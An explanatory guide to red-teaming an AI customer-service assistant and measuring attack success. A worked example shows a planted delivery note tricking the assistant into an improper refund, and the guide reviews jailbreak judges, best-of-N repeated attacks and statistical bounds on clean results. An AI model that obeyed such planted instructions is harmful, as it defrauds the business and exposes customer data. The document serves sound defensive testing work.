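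Kurakin and colleagues built a swarm of attacking agents, organized in teams that share notes and see one another's best attempts. The attacks had goals that were harmless but unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the planted text is meant to make the target agent record medical readings. Using harmless goals helps distinguish a model that ignores planted instructions from one that obeys them unless they look dangerous. The swarm could reliably beat models that had seemed robust to contest attacks, and it did better when stronger models ran it. The researchers had switched off the protections around Gemini, so they tested the models rather than the products.

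Most of these attackers are private because their developers fear misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker that anyone could download and run, Siren, and it rarely succeeded even against an older generation of models. If the retailer ran Siren and found nothing, that would most likely be because Siren is weak.

#### Are people or machines better?

The two best-known comparisons of human and automated attackers had opposite results. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers.

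The comparisons involved different kinds of attackers. Nasr and colleagues compared the pooled efforts of more than 500 people with a general search method. OpenAI trained GPT-Red specifically for attacking, with as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that type. OpenAI was also reporting on its own system, and it does not say in its post how many attempts each side made. The best automated attackers are now probably better than most people at finding words that achieve a stated goal, but the retailer does not have such an attacker, and somebody still has to think of the goals.

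### A rule for using all three

People should look for new kinds of attack, an automated attacker should search for variations on each kind, and a fixed list should include every attack that has worked. An older OpenAI post divides the work in a similar way: people contribute variety, and automation produces examples at a larger scale. After a fix, testers should run the list first because it takes few resources. If none of those attacks work, people and the automated attacker should look for new attacks on the changed system, since the fix may have stopped only the attacks on the list.

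For the retailer, with invented numbers, this could work as follows.

1. Before hiring anyone, the retailer runs a published list of attacks against the staging copy. If an old attack works, the retailer fixes the weakness. If none works, it carries on without drawing any conclusion.
2. Two specialists spend three days with the system prompt, the refund code and the logs. One of them discovers that the assistant will refund a coat if a delivery note claims that the warehouse already has it.
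3. The automated attacker starts from that note. It tries other wordings, other languages and the other entry points, and finds thirty more versions that work.
4. The testers add all 31 attacks to the list but show the developers only twenty. After the developers make a fix, the testers run the whole list several times.
5. If every attack fails, the specialists and the automated attacker try to beat the new version, knowing how the fix works.

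The eleven hidden attacks help the retailer tell a general fix from a narrow one. Suppose the developers add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to distrust delivery notes. The twenty attacks they saw might all fail while several of the hidden ones, sent by email, still succeed. If the developers instead make the refund code check for a warehouse scan, all 31 should fail, and a reviewer can read the code to see why. The specialists would then have to look for a way to fake the scan, or target the customer records instead.

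## Scoring attacks and repeating attempts

When the retailer's testers rerun their 31 attacks after a fix, they need to decide how to tell whether each attempt worked and how many attempts to make. An attack that works once in fifty tries will probably fail every time if they try it only five times. A poor judge can make the opposite error by counting a useless reply as a success.

### Judging by the reply

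Phrase matching is the judge that needs the least compute. It counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no listed refusal phrase. It is fast and always scores the same reply the same way, but it detects only refusals that use a listed phrase.

In an extreme example, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) tested eight attacks, including one that translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching counted this attack as successful on 96.0% of requests across three small open models, the highest rate of the eight. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

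Testers can use a model as the judge in two ways. They can use a classifier trained to sort harmful replies from harmless ones, or they can give a general language model written scoring instructions, called a judge prompt. Both can score thousands of replies, and both can in principle recognise an answer that is useless but contains no refusal. They also make mistakes. For an attack that wraps the request in layers of science fiction, the study's classifier counted no successes, while its judge prompt counted successes on 37.3% of requests. Someone has to read the replies to find out which was wrong.

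Human review is slow, and its quality depends on what the reviewer knows. A programmer can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

### What 76 papers counted as success

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Sixty-six of the papers reported an attack success rate, but only five had developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, 18 left it to the judging model, and 23 gave none. To judge whether attacks succeeded, 39 papers used classifiers, 35 used judge prompts, 14 used phrase matching and 13 used people. Some papers used more than one method.

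The researchers then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran two attacks on two older Llama models, using 520 harmful requests, and had eight automated judges each score all 2,080 replies. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 replies from one attack by hand, following a guideline fixed in advance, and found 48 successes. The table compares four of the automated judges with those labels.

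| Judge | Successes it found (of 48) | Successes it missed | Other replies it counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 41 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 45 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 13 | 35 | 45 |

OpenAI Moderation counted 58 successes, close to the human total, but humans had counted only 13 of those replies as successes. A judge can produce a plausible success rate while getting most of the individual successes wrong. OpenAI Moderation scores the reply without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It also has no category for misinformation, which accounted for 23 of its misses.

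Wan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best judge, a GPT-4o prompt that stated its criteria and asked for a yes or no, had a kappa of 0.81. OpenAI Moderation had a kappa of 0.21. Another prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 5. A cutoff of 3 gave a success rate of 4.6%, the same as the human reviewer's. Counting only the top rating, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

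The choice of judge could change which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier counted more successful attacks on Llama 2 than on Llama 3 (4.4% versus 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation counted fewer (3.5% versus 7.7%). The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

Some of these disagreements are about what should count as a success. If a model asked for fake news writes an obviously silly story about a pizza-powered car, it has done what the user asked, but nobody is likely to believe the story. Wan and colleagues' guideline counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. For weapons and hacking, it counted any reply that gave steps, even if the steps would not have worked. Another team could reasonably choose differently, and one person assigned the labels, so the count of 48 successes is not definitive, though readers can inspect the criterion behind it.

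All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes, so a team with little time could run several dissimilar judges and have people read the replies on which they disagree. The team should also read a sample of the rest, since all the judges may make the same mistake.

### Scoring the request before the answer

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a more detailed method that Scale AI uses to test models for clients. The post is partly an advertisement for Scale's testing service, but the method is easy to assess on its merits.

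Graders give each conversation two scores. They first score what the user asked for, from the prompt alone, because seeing the answer can lead them to judge the request by how dangerous the answer is. They then read the answer and score how much closer it brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only needs a target.

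Severity depends on both scores. If a model writes a working vulnerability scanner, Scale rates this as a medium finding when the user wanted to check their own code and as a critical one when the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting a tool into three harmless-looking requests. They also ignore cover stories and score what the user asked for. Refusing a legitimate request can also count as a failure.

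In September 2026, Scale sent six models 1,849 prompts, each a single message written by a person. A language model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which has open weights, gave such an answer to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. Because the set of prompts was fixed, these rates do not measure what someone could get by rewording a refused request. Oathout and colleagues also recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having security experts judge what it builds.

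### Checking what the assistant did

The retailer uses the payment ledger to identify failures, so it does not have to decide whether a reply about a coat is harmful. A promised refund that is never paid does not count as a failure. Some developers also score attacks by their effects. In Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser, described in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a program inside each test environment checks whether the attack worked.

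Testers can also check for success one step earlier, in the model's output. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) counted an attack as successful when the model produced the planted tool call with the attacker's text in it. If the retailer's refund code rejected that call, the attack would have worked on the model but not on the system. Testers should record both results, because a later change to the code might let the same call through.

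Checks of the effect can also go wrong. If the payment company processes refunds overnight, a program that reads the ledger after five minutes will not find the refund. Disclosures are harder to detect. The testers can search every outgoing message for the invented addresses in the staging copy, but a search for "14 Mill Lane" will miss the address if the assistant translated it, spelled it out letter by letter or described it as the house beside the mill. A person or a model therefore has to read the messages in every run where the log shows that the assistant opened another customer's record.

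Testers who use a model for scoring should check it against a small set of human-labelled replies and report its version, prompt and cutoff, as Wan and colleagues recommend.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an attack has a fixed chance *p* of working each time and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one of them works is therefore

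1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success (*p*), the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, in ten attempts and 63.4% in a hundred. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance. When *k* × *p* is small, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is close to *k* × *p*.

*LaCache* (2026) studied attacks on systems that store a language model's answers and reuse them for similar questions, and compared this formula with a simulation. For 50 attempts, the formula gave 19.02% and the simulation 19.01%. But the simulation drew each attempt independently from a pool of recorded attacks, so the close match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that a real attacker's attempts are independent.

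*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* examined a model's actual outputs, although the model was very small. Attempts were close to independent overall. The best type of attack worked about half the time, and at that rate the formula gives a more than 99% chance of at least one success within ten attempts. Resending a single prompt ten times gave an estimated 93.6%, with a margin of error from 82.2% to 98.9%. This figure is probably lower because some prompts of the same type work better than others, so an attacker gains less from resending a poor one.

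An attacker who learns from each failure breaks the assumption in the other direction, because *p* rises with each attempt. The formula describes an attacker who repeats the same attempt, so a skilled attacker can succeed more often than it predicts.

A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. Phrase matching wrongly counted as successes 2.7% of the replies that Wan and colleagues' human reviewer had marked as failed attacks. If errors at that rate fell at random, attacks on a perfectly safe model would appear to succeed for 94% of requests after 100 attempts at each.

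Not all researchers use this any-attempt rule. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers the stricter rule that every attempt must work. The probability of that is *p*^*k*, which falls as *k* rises. Suppose a report gives a success rate of 60% over ten attempts, and every objective has the same *p*. Then *p* is about 9% under the any-attempt rule and about 95% under the all-attempts rule. The stricter rule helps measure how reliable an attack is, but a fraudster at the retailer needs only one refund, so the retailer should use the any-attempt rule.

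### How an average can mislead

The formula takes a single value of *p*, but a test usually gives an average over many objectives. The table shows three imaginary assistants, each with 100 objectives and an average success rate of 1% per attempt. Each figure is the expected share of objectives achieved within the given number of attempts per objective.

| How the 1% is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
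|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly: every objective has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Unevenly: most chances are near zero, a few much higher | 1% | 7.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% |
| On one objective: it always falls, the other 99 never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The average success rate after one attempt per objective would not distinguish these assistants. The owner of the assistant with a single weak objective can find that serious fault at once and fix it. When the chances are spread evenly across objectives, there is no obvious fault to fix, but an attacker who keeps trying would achieve most of the objectives.

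The uneven case uses a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for describing how a probability varies. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the same assumption about how the chance of success varies between requests. The distribution's average is *α* / (*α* + *β*), where *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 9.9 in this case. For large *k*, the share of objectives not yet achieved shrinks roughly in proportion to *k*^−*α*, so making ten times as many attempts achieves only about a fifth of the remaining objectives. Whenever the chance of success differs between objectives, putting the average into the simple formula overstates how many will be achieved.

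Published figures often don't show how successful attacks are spread across environments. When Anthropic tested its browser extension, it gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment, but reported successes as a share of the attacks that the model encountered. Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. If every attempt had that chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once in about 76% of environments. That percentage could be very small if the successes were all in a few environments.

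### Experiments with repeated attacks

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes an influential early experiment. The researchers planted instructions in material that an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would read. The instructions covered five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying the user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

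If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the success rate after 25 attempts would have been close to 100% rather than 80%, so some attacks must have kept failing. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately. A low success rate for the ransom attack may matter more than a high one for the harmless email. In another part of the study, new attacks written for this model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. This result covers only one old model, but it suggests that testers should improve their attacks before repeating them many times.

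In 2024, other researchers turned repetition into an attack method called best-of-*N* sampling, which sends up to *N* randomly varied versions of a request and succeeds if any one of them works. Developers have since used the same idea to measure their models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that runs the public contests. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. From a starting rate of 4.7%, the simple formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close to the measured rate, but 99% for a hundred, which is far above the measured 63%.

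Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives results for a newer set of 1,130 contest attacks in 28 scenarios. Against Opus 5, an attacker's chance of success rose from 0.2% with one attempt to 2.0% with fifteen. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from 3.1% to 20.0%, while the simple formula would give 38%. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had added safeguards. The attacks were a fixed list, so these figures probably understate how often an attacker who adapted to either model could succeed.

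The same card reports tests in which an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. The results for Opus 5, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, closely resemble those of the imaginary assistants.

| Test | Attempts that worked | Scenarios with at least one success | What the simple formula would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% of scenarios |
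| Using a computer by its screen | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% of scenarios |

The share of attempts that succeeded was almost the same in both tests, but the successes in the coding test were spread over a third of the scenarios, while those in the computer-use test were all in one. About 15 of the 200 attempts on that scenario succeeded. A company that used Opus 5 for coding would have weaknesses in many places, while one that used it to operate a computer might need to deal with only one kind of task.

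The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to another model, Mythos 5, in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt rose from eight to eleven. Someone who saw only the share of successful attempts would think the safeguard had helped slightly, though chance may explain both changes.

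Few developers publish attack success rates for repeated attempts. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Only Anthropic's showed how the success rate of prompt injection rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, for known attacks. Buyers of other models may need outside tests, such as one VentureBeat cites by Promptfoo, a maker of testing software. Promptfoo's jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in conversations of several turns. That increase reflects the longer conversations as well as the repeated attempts.

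#### Asking the same thing a hundred times

The 100-reply experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested the effect of repetition without any attack. The researchers sent the 50 harmful requests, exactly as written, to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. With one reply per request, none of the three automated judges found a success. With 100 replies per request, phrase matching gave the 100% success rate mentioned earlier, and the judge prompt gave 50%. One researcher looked through the replies and put the rate at about 42%, or 21 requests.

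Some replies without a refusal were incoherent text containing a few words from the request, which helps explain the 100%. The 42% is informal because the researcher used no written criteria, but it is close to the judge prompt's 50% and far from zero.

The study also shows that the number of attempts can change which attack looks best. Against Vicuna, an attack that reworded requests succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies, while the science-fiction attack succeeded on 32% with one reply. When the researchers allowed each attack five replies, rewording fell to 16% and the science-fiction attack rose to 66%. They had also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. A comparison of two attacks or two models should still give both the same budget and state it.

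### How many attempts to make

The retailer should set *k* at the number of attempts a real attacker could make before somebody stopped him. This number will differ between entry points. Suppose the fraud team closes a customer's account after five rejected refund claims, and a fraudster can open ten accounts. He gets about 50 attempts through the chat window. If nobody counts failed claims by email, he might send 500 emails before anyone noticed. An attack with a 0.5% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once 22% of the time through the chat window and 92% of the time by email. The retailer might reduce its risk more by limiting failed email claims than by adding another line to the system prompt.

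*LLMail-Inject* (2025) gives some idea of how persistent attackers can be. It reports on a contest in which teams tried to get hidden instructions past the defences of an email assistant. Teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against one defence, 159 against another and 506 against the strongest. The number of submissions varied very widely between teams, so a few persistent teams probably raised these averages a good deal. The teams also changed their attacks as they went, so sending 500 copies of one email would not be an equivalent test.

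Detection may come at random, rather than after a set number of failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt leads to a block with probability *d*. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*). If *p* is 1% and *d* is 5%, this is 16.8%. A block would come after about 20 failures on average, and the simpler formula with *k* = 20 gives 18.2%, so it is a good approximation here.

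The retailer should measure *d* rather than guess it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* estimated how often ten attempts would beat a set of defences that included a detector. Nobody had measured how well the detector worked, so the estimate was 86.5% under one assumption about it and 99.8% under another. The retailer's testers can run their attacks on the staging copy with its monitoring switched on, count the alerts, and check that somebody would have acted on them.

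*LaCache* notes that an attacker who needs over a hundred attempts becomes much more visible to systems that monitor how often messages arrive and whether they repeat. This is a fair argument against setting *k* at a million. But an attacker can reword each message or hide his attacks among ordinary questions. If one message in ten is hostile, he needs ten times as many messages, but the same number of hostile attempts, for the same chance of success. Testers should therefore count hostile attempts when they choose *k*, and treat a limit on total messages as a separate obstacle.

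Account limits can also understate the number of attempts, because a fraudster can practise elsewhere or share a promising message with others. If he posts it on a forum, a hundred customers might each try it once, and no single account would look suspicious. Planted text can get several attempts from one submission. A hostile delivery note gets another attempt every time the assistant opens the order, so if the customer writes in five times, the note gets five attempts.

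The retailer could therefore allow 100 attempts for each chat objective, twice what the account limit suggests, and 500 for each email objective. The testers should record every attempt in order and continue after the first success. From this log, they can calculate the success rate for one attempt, for ten and for the full number, and see which objectives were achieved.

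## What a test that finds nothing allows one to claim

Suppose none of the attempts in the retailer's test log succeeded. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people often read red teaming as a guarantee, although it can prove only that a weakness exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because bugs often escape red teams, particularly those with little access or few resources. Both warnings are fair, but a clean result still puts an upper limit on the risk if the testers know how many independent attempts they made. CSET therefore goes too far when it also says that red teaming, as people now do it, gives no quantifiable results about risk. The limit may be reassuring or almost worthless, depending on how rare a failure the retailer needs to rule out.

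### The upper bound after zero failures

Count each attack that works as a failure, and let *p* be the failure rate per attempt. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of *n* clean attempts in a row, falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* attempts produce no failures and *n* is more than about thirty, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is very close to 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. For 520 attempts, the exact bound is 0.57% and the shortcut gives 0.58%. The clean test therefore does not rule out a system that would fail about 5,700 times in a million comparable conversations.

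The 95% confidence attached to this bound means that a system with a failure rate above 0.57% would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the retailer's system has a failure rate below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what the retailer had reason to believe before the test. The lower bound remains zero however many clean attempts the testers make. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the method, because the same clean result is consistent with a model that never fails and one that fails very rarely.

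The bound applies only to what the testers counted. Suppose they made 200 clean attempts, twenty at each of ten objectives. The average failure rate across the objectives is below 1.5%, but the bound for any single objective is 13.9%, because only twenty attempts tested it. A retailer that quotes 1.5% for refund fraud, one of the ten objectives, is counting 180 attempts that tested the other nine.

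Matching the number of test attempts to the attacker's is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it gives too few attempts to rule them out. If all 500 of the retailer's attempts at an email objective come out clean, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.6% per attempt. At that rate, a fraudster who made 500 similar attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the bound is the rate at which 500 attempts would all fail 5% of the time. To claim with the same confidence that this fraudster has at most a 10% chance, the testers would need about 14,200 clean attempts.

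### How far a clean result should change a belief

A likelihood ratio shows how much more confident the retailer should be after the test, which an upper bound does not. It compares how often a bad system and an acceptable one would each pass. Kaur (2026) uses this measure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint by one author at the research arm of a security-testing firm. Nobody seems to have published a reply or an independent check. The assumptions deserve more scrutiny than the mathematics, which is old, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone with a calculator can redo the main figures.

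Kaur supposes that the system has either an elevated failure rate or an acceptable one, and usually sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^*n*

AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of passing all of them, and a system that fails 0.5% of the time has about a 7.4% chance. Passing a test of this modest size is therefore strong evidence for the lower failure rate over the higher one, because that result is roughly fourteen times as likely at the lower rate. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now put the chance of the higher one at about 7%.

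With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the worse system would pass 59.4% of the time and the better one 77.1% of the time. The ratio is 0.77, so someone who began with a 50% estimate that the system was the worse one should lower it only to about 44% after a pass. Passing is weak evidence of security when a bad system would pass more than half the time.

The table gives Kaur's figures for how many independent prompts a clean test needs.

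| What the clean result should achieve | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worse system | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Come up less than 5% of the time if the rate is the elevated one | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

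Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many prompts. The eight public test suites Kaur looked at ranged from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A clean test can therefore be good evidence against common failures and very weak evidence against rare ones. For this reason, Kaur rejects both treating any clean test as proof of safety and dismissing benchmarks as close to worthless.

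#### Choosing how much evidence is enough

How far the odds need to fall depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose releasing a weak assistant would cost the retailer ten times as much as needlessly delaying a sound one. The retailer should then release the assistant only if the odds that it is weak are one to ten or lower. If the retailer starts from even odds, the clean result has to cut them to a tenth, which takes 458 prompts for a 1% rate and 4,602 for a 0.1% rate.

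The starting odds matter as much as the costs, so good static review can reduce the amount of testing needed. If reading the refund code has lowered the odds to one to five, a clean test only has to halve them, and 138 or 1,386 prompts are enough.

Ruling out very rare failures would take more prompts than anyone could feasibly run, a limit Kaur puts at 100,000 independent prompts. Even after that many, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare, since the rates for the worst harms are disputed and mostly unmeasured. But where a failure might be that rare, Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of writing longer lists of prompts. The retailer already has such evidence for refunds above £200 in a line of code.

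This boundary is only approximate. The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption, and contestants in Gray Swan's 2025 contest made about 1.8 million attempts, though many of those built on one another. Setting the acceptable rate at half the elevated one also makes the two systems hard to tell apart. If the alternative were a system that never failed, the retailer would need about half as many prompts to halve the odds. Neither a ceiling of 1.8 million nor this alternative would move the boundary by more than a factor of about twenty, while the rates in question span several powers of ten.

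#### One failure against a clean sheet

Kaur also calculates that with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure whenever the elevated rate is above about 0.13%. At a rate of 1%, for example, testers should expect about five failures in 520 attempts, so seeing only one suggests the rate is lower. The calculation is correct but easy to misread, because it concerns how often the system fails, not whether anyone can make it fail at all. One repeatable failure proves that someone can make it fail, and no clean test can rule that out. The retailer needs to know both, since a fraudster who has found a repeatable way to get refunds can exploit it even if the average failure rate is low.

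Comparing two systems is harder than setting an upper limit on one system's failure rate. Kaur estimates that testers would need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 22.6%. A retailer choosing between two suppliers with nearly clean AdvBench results would therefore have little reason to prefer either. Larger samples would not always help, because the two results may not measure the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparing unlike quantities.

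### Three reasons the real number is smaller

The 0.57% bound assumes that the 520 prompts were independent draws from the conversations it is supposed to describe, an assumption most tests do not meet.

People who write prompt lists often reword a few templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within it. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is 520 / 1.9, or about 274.

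Kaur warns against using the effective size of 274 in the formula for the upper bound, because it describes how much a count varies and is not a real number of attempts. Using it would give a bound of about 1.1%. Kaur instead recommends a model in which each group has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For 52 groups of ten with the same correlation, that model gives a bound of 0.82%. With either bound, the clean result supports a weaker claim than it first seemed to. The model also raises the chance that a system with a 0.1% failure rate passes the test from 59.4% to 69.5%.

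This problem is severe in the retailer's list of 31 attacks, because 30 of them are versions of one delivery note. If those 30 always succeeded or failed together, their correlation would be 1 and they would count as a single attempt. Sending each one ten times would produce 300 log entries but very little more evidence about other kinds of attack.

An adaptive attack reduces the number of independent trials further, because the attacker chooses each message in light of the last reply. Kaur counts a specialist's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages. A second trial requires a different person, or a new random seed for an automated attacker, starting without notes from the first. After one failed campaign, the upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 95%, which is too high to be useful. After five separate failures, it is still 45%.

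An automated attacker can run many separate campaigns more easily than people can. But if the same model runs all of them, they will share its blind spots, and forty campaigns may all fail because the model never tries an approach that would have worked.

The prompts may also differ from those the system receives in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public list, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real users had put to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, prompts within the benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. Some difference is expected, because most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes. Kaur does not claim to show how much the lists differ from real attacks, since no large public collection of real attacks exists.

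The retailer's bound of 5,700 failures in a million therefore applies to conversations like those in the test. If one conversation in a thousand is hostile, and the hostile ones resemble the test's attacks, the bound falls to about six failures in a million conversations, plus any failures in ordinary ones. If the hostile conversations use better attacks than the test did, the test sets no limit on how often they succeed.

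### Running the same test on a weak system

Even when a campaign counts as a single trial, one run by a capable team can provide as much evidence of safety as thousands of fixed prompts. The retailer has to show that the team is capable by using a positive control, which is the same test run on a system the retailer knows to be vulnerable.

The retailer could keep a copy of the assistant from before the developers fixed the delivery-note weakness, and have new testers attack both versions without telling them about the weakness. If they usually get an improper refund from the old version and never from the new one, that is some evidence that the fix worked. If they get none from either version, the clean result on the new one is little evidence that it is secure, because the same testers missed a weakness known to be in the old one.

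Kaur quantifies this using the chance that a campaign succeeds against a vulnerable system and the chance that it reports success against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, a campaign is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against a vulnerable one, so a failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is vulnerable to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence about a 0.1% failure rate.

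The rates are illustrative, and the comparison somewhat favors the campaign, because the campaign only has to distinguish a system that the team beats nine times in ten from one that it beats once in ten, whereas the fixed list has to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%. The failed campaign is strong evidence that the assistant is not as weak as the control, but poor evidence against a subtler weakness that the same team would find one time in five.

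The choice of control therefore matters. An assistant with no system prompt and no filters would be easy to beat, so success against it would prove little about the team. A better control contains a weakness about as hard to find as the ones the retailer is worried about. The team also has to attack it more than a few times. Nine successes in ten campaigns suggest a rate of 90%, but a true rate of 61% would still produce at least nine successes about one time in twenty. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the success rate measured on the control may also overstate how well the same test works on the real system.

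Attack success rate alone cannot show how informative a test is, because it leaves out how often the test also succeeds against an acceptable system. If testers counted any refund as a success, they would score highly against every working assistant, secure or not, and a clean result would probably mean that the refund tool was down. In Kaur's terms, a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against vulnerable and acceptable systems alike provides no evidence when it fails. If the procedure succeeds against 90% of vulnerable systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five campaigns that find nothing provide less evidence than one such campaign with rates of 90% and 10%.

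*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a real case in which a red-teaming tool reported many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the scorers supplied with most such tools detect about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 1% of attempts succeed, only about 3% of the replies such a scorer flags are real successes.

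A judge that misses successful attacks can make a bad result look clean. In tests by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI Moderation caught only 13 of 48 successful attacks. If a judge with that detection rate found no failures in 520 attempts, the upper bound on the real failure rate would be about 2.1% rather than 0.57%. A positive control can reveal the problem before anyone relies on the result, as long as the retailer scores the control with the same judge.

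Engineers who check software proofs have also planted faults to test their own checks. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports doing this with a system of automatic checks for programs written by AI agents. The planted faults included seven tests that could pass without checking anything. The system accepted all seven at first, and none after the researchers added a new check. Until then, a clean run had been no evidence that faults of that kind were absent.

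### Extrapolating from near misses

A log that records only success or failure omits how likely each attack was to succeed. If an attack with a 1% chance of working and another with a one-in-a-billion chance both fail, their entries are the same. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used differences in these probabilities to predict failures at a scale much larger than the test.

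Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a particular harmful output. They then looked only at the prompts with the highest probabilities, since these account for much of the risk. As the number of prompts grows, the highest probability tends to rise in a fairly regular way. If *p* is a prompt's probability, the highest values of −log(−log *p*) rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted that line to the ten highest values in a test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

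In a simplified example with two invented points, the worst of 1,000 attacks works 1% of the time and the tenth worst works 0.1% of the time. If each attack were tried once, very probably none would work. But the line through those points predicts that the worst of 10,000 such attacks would work about 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

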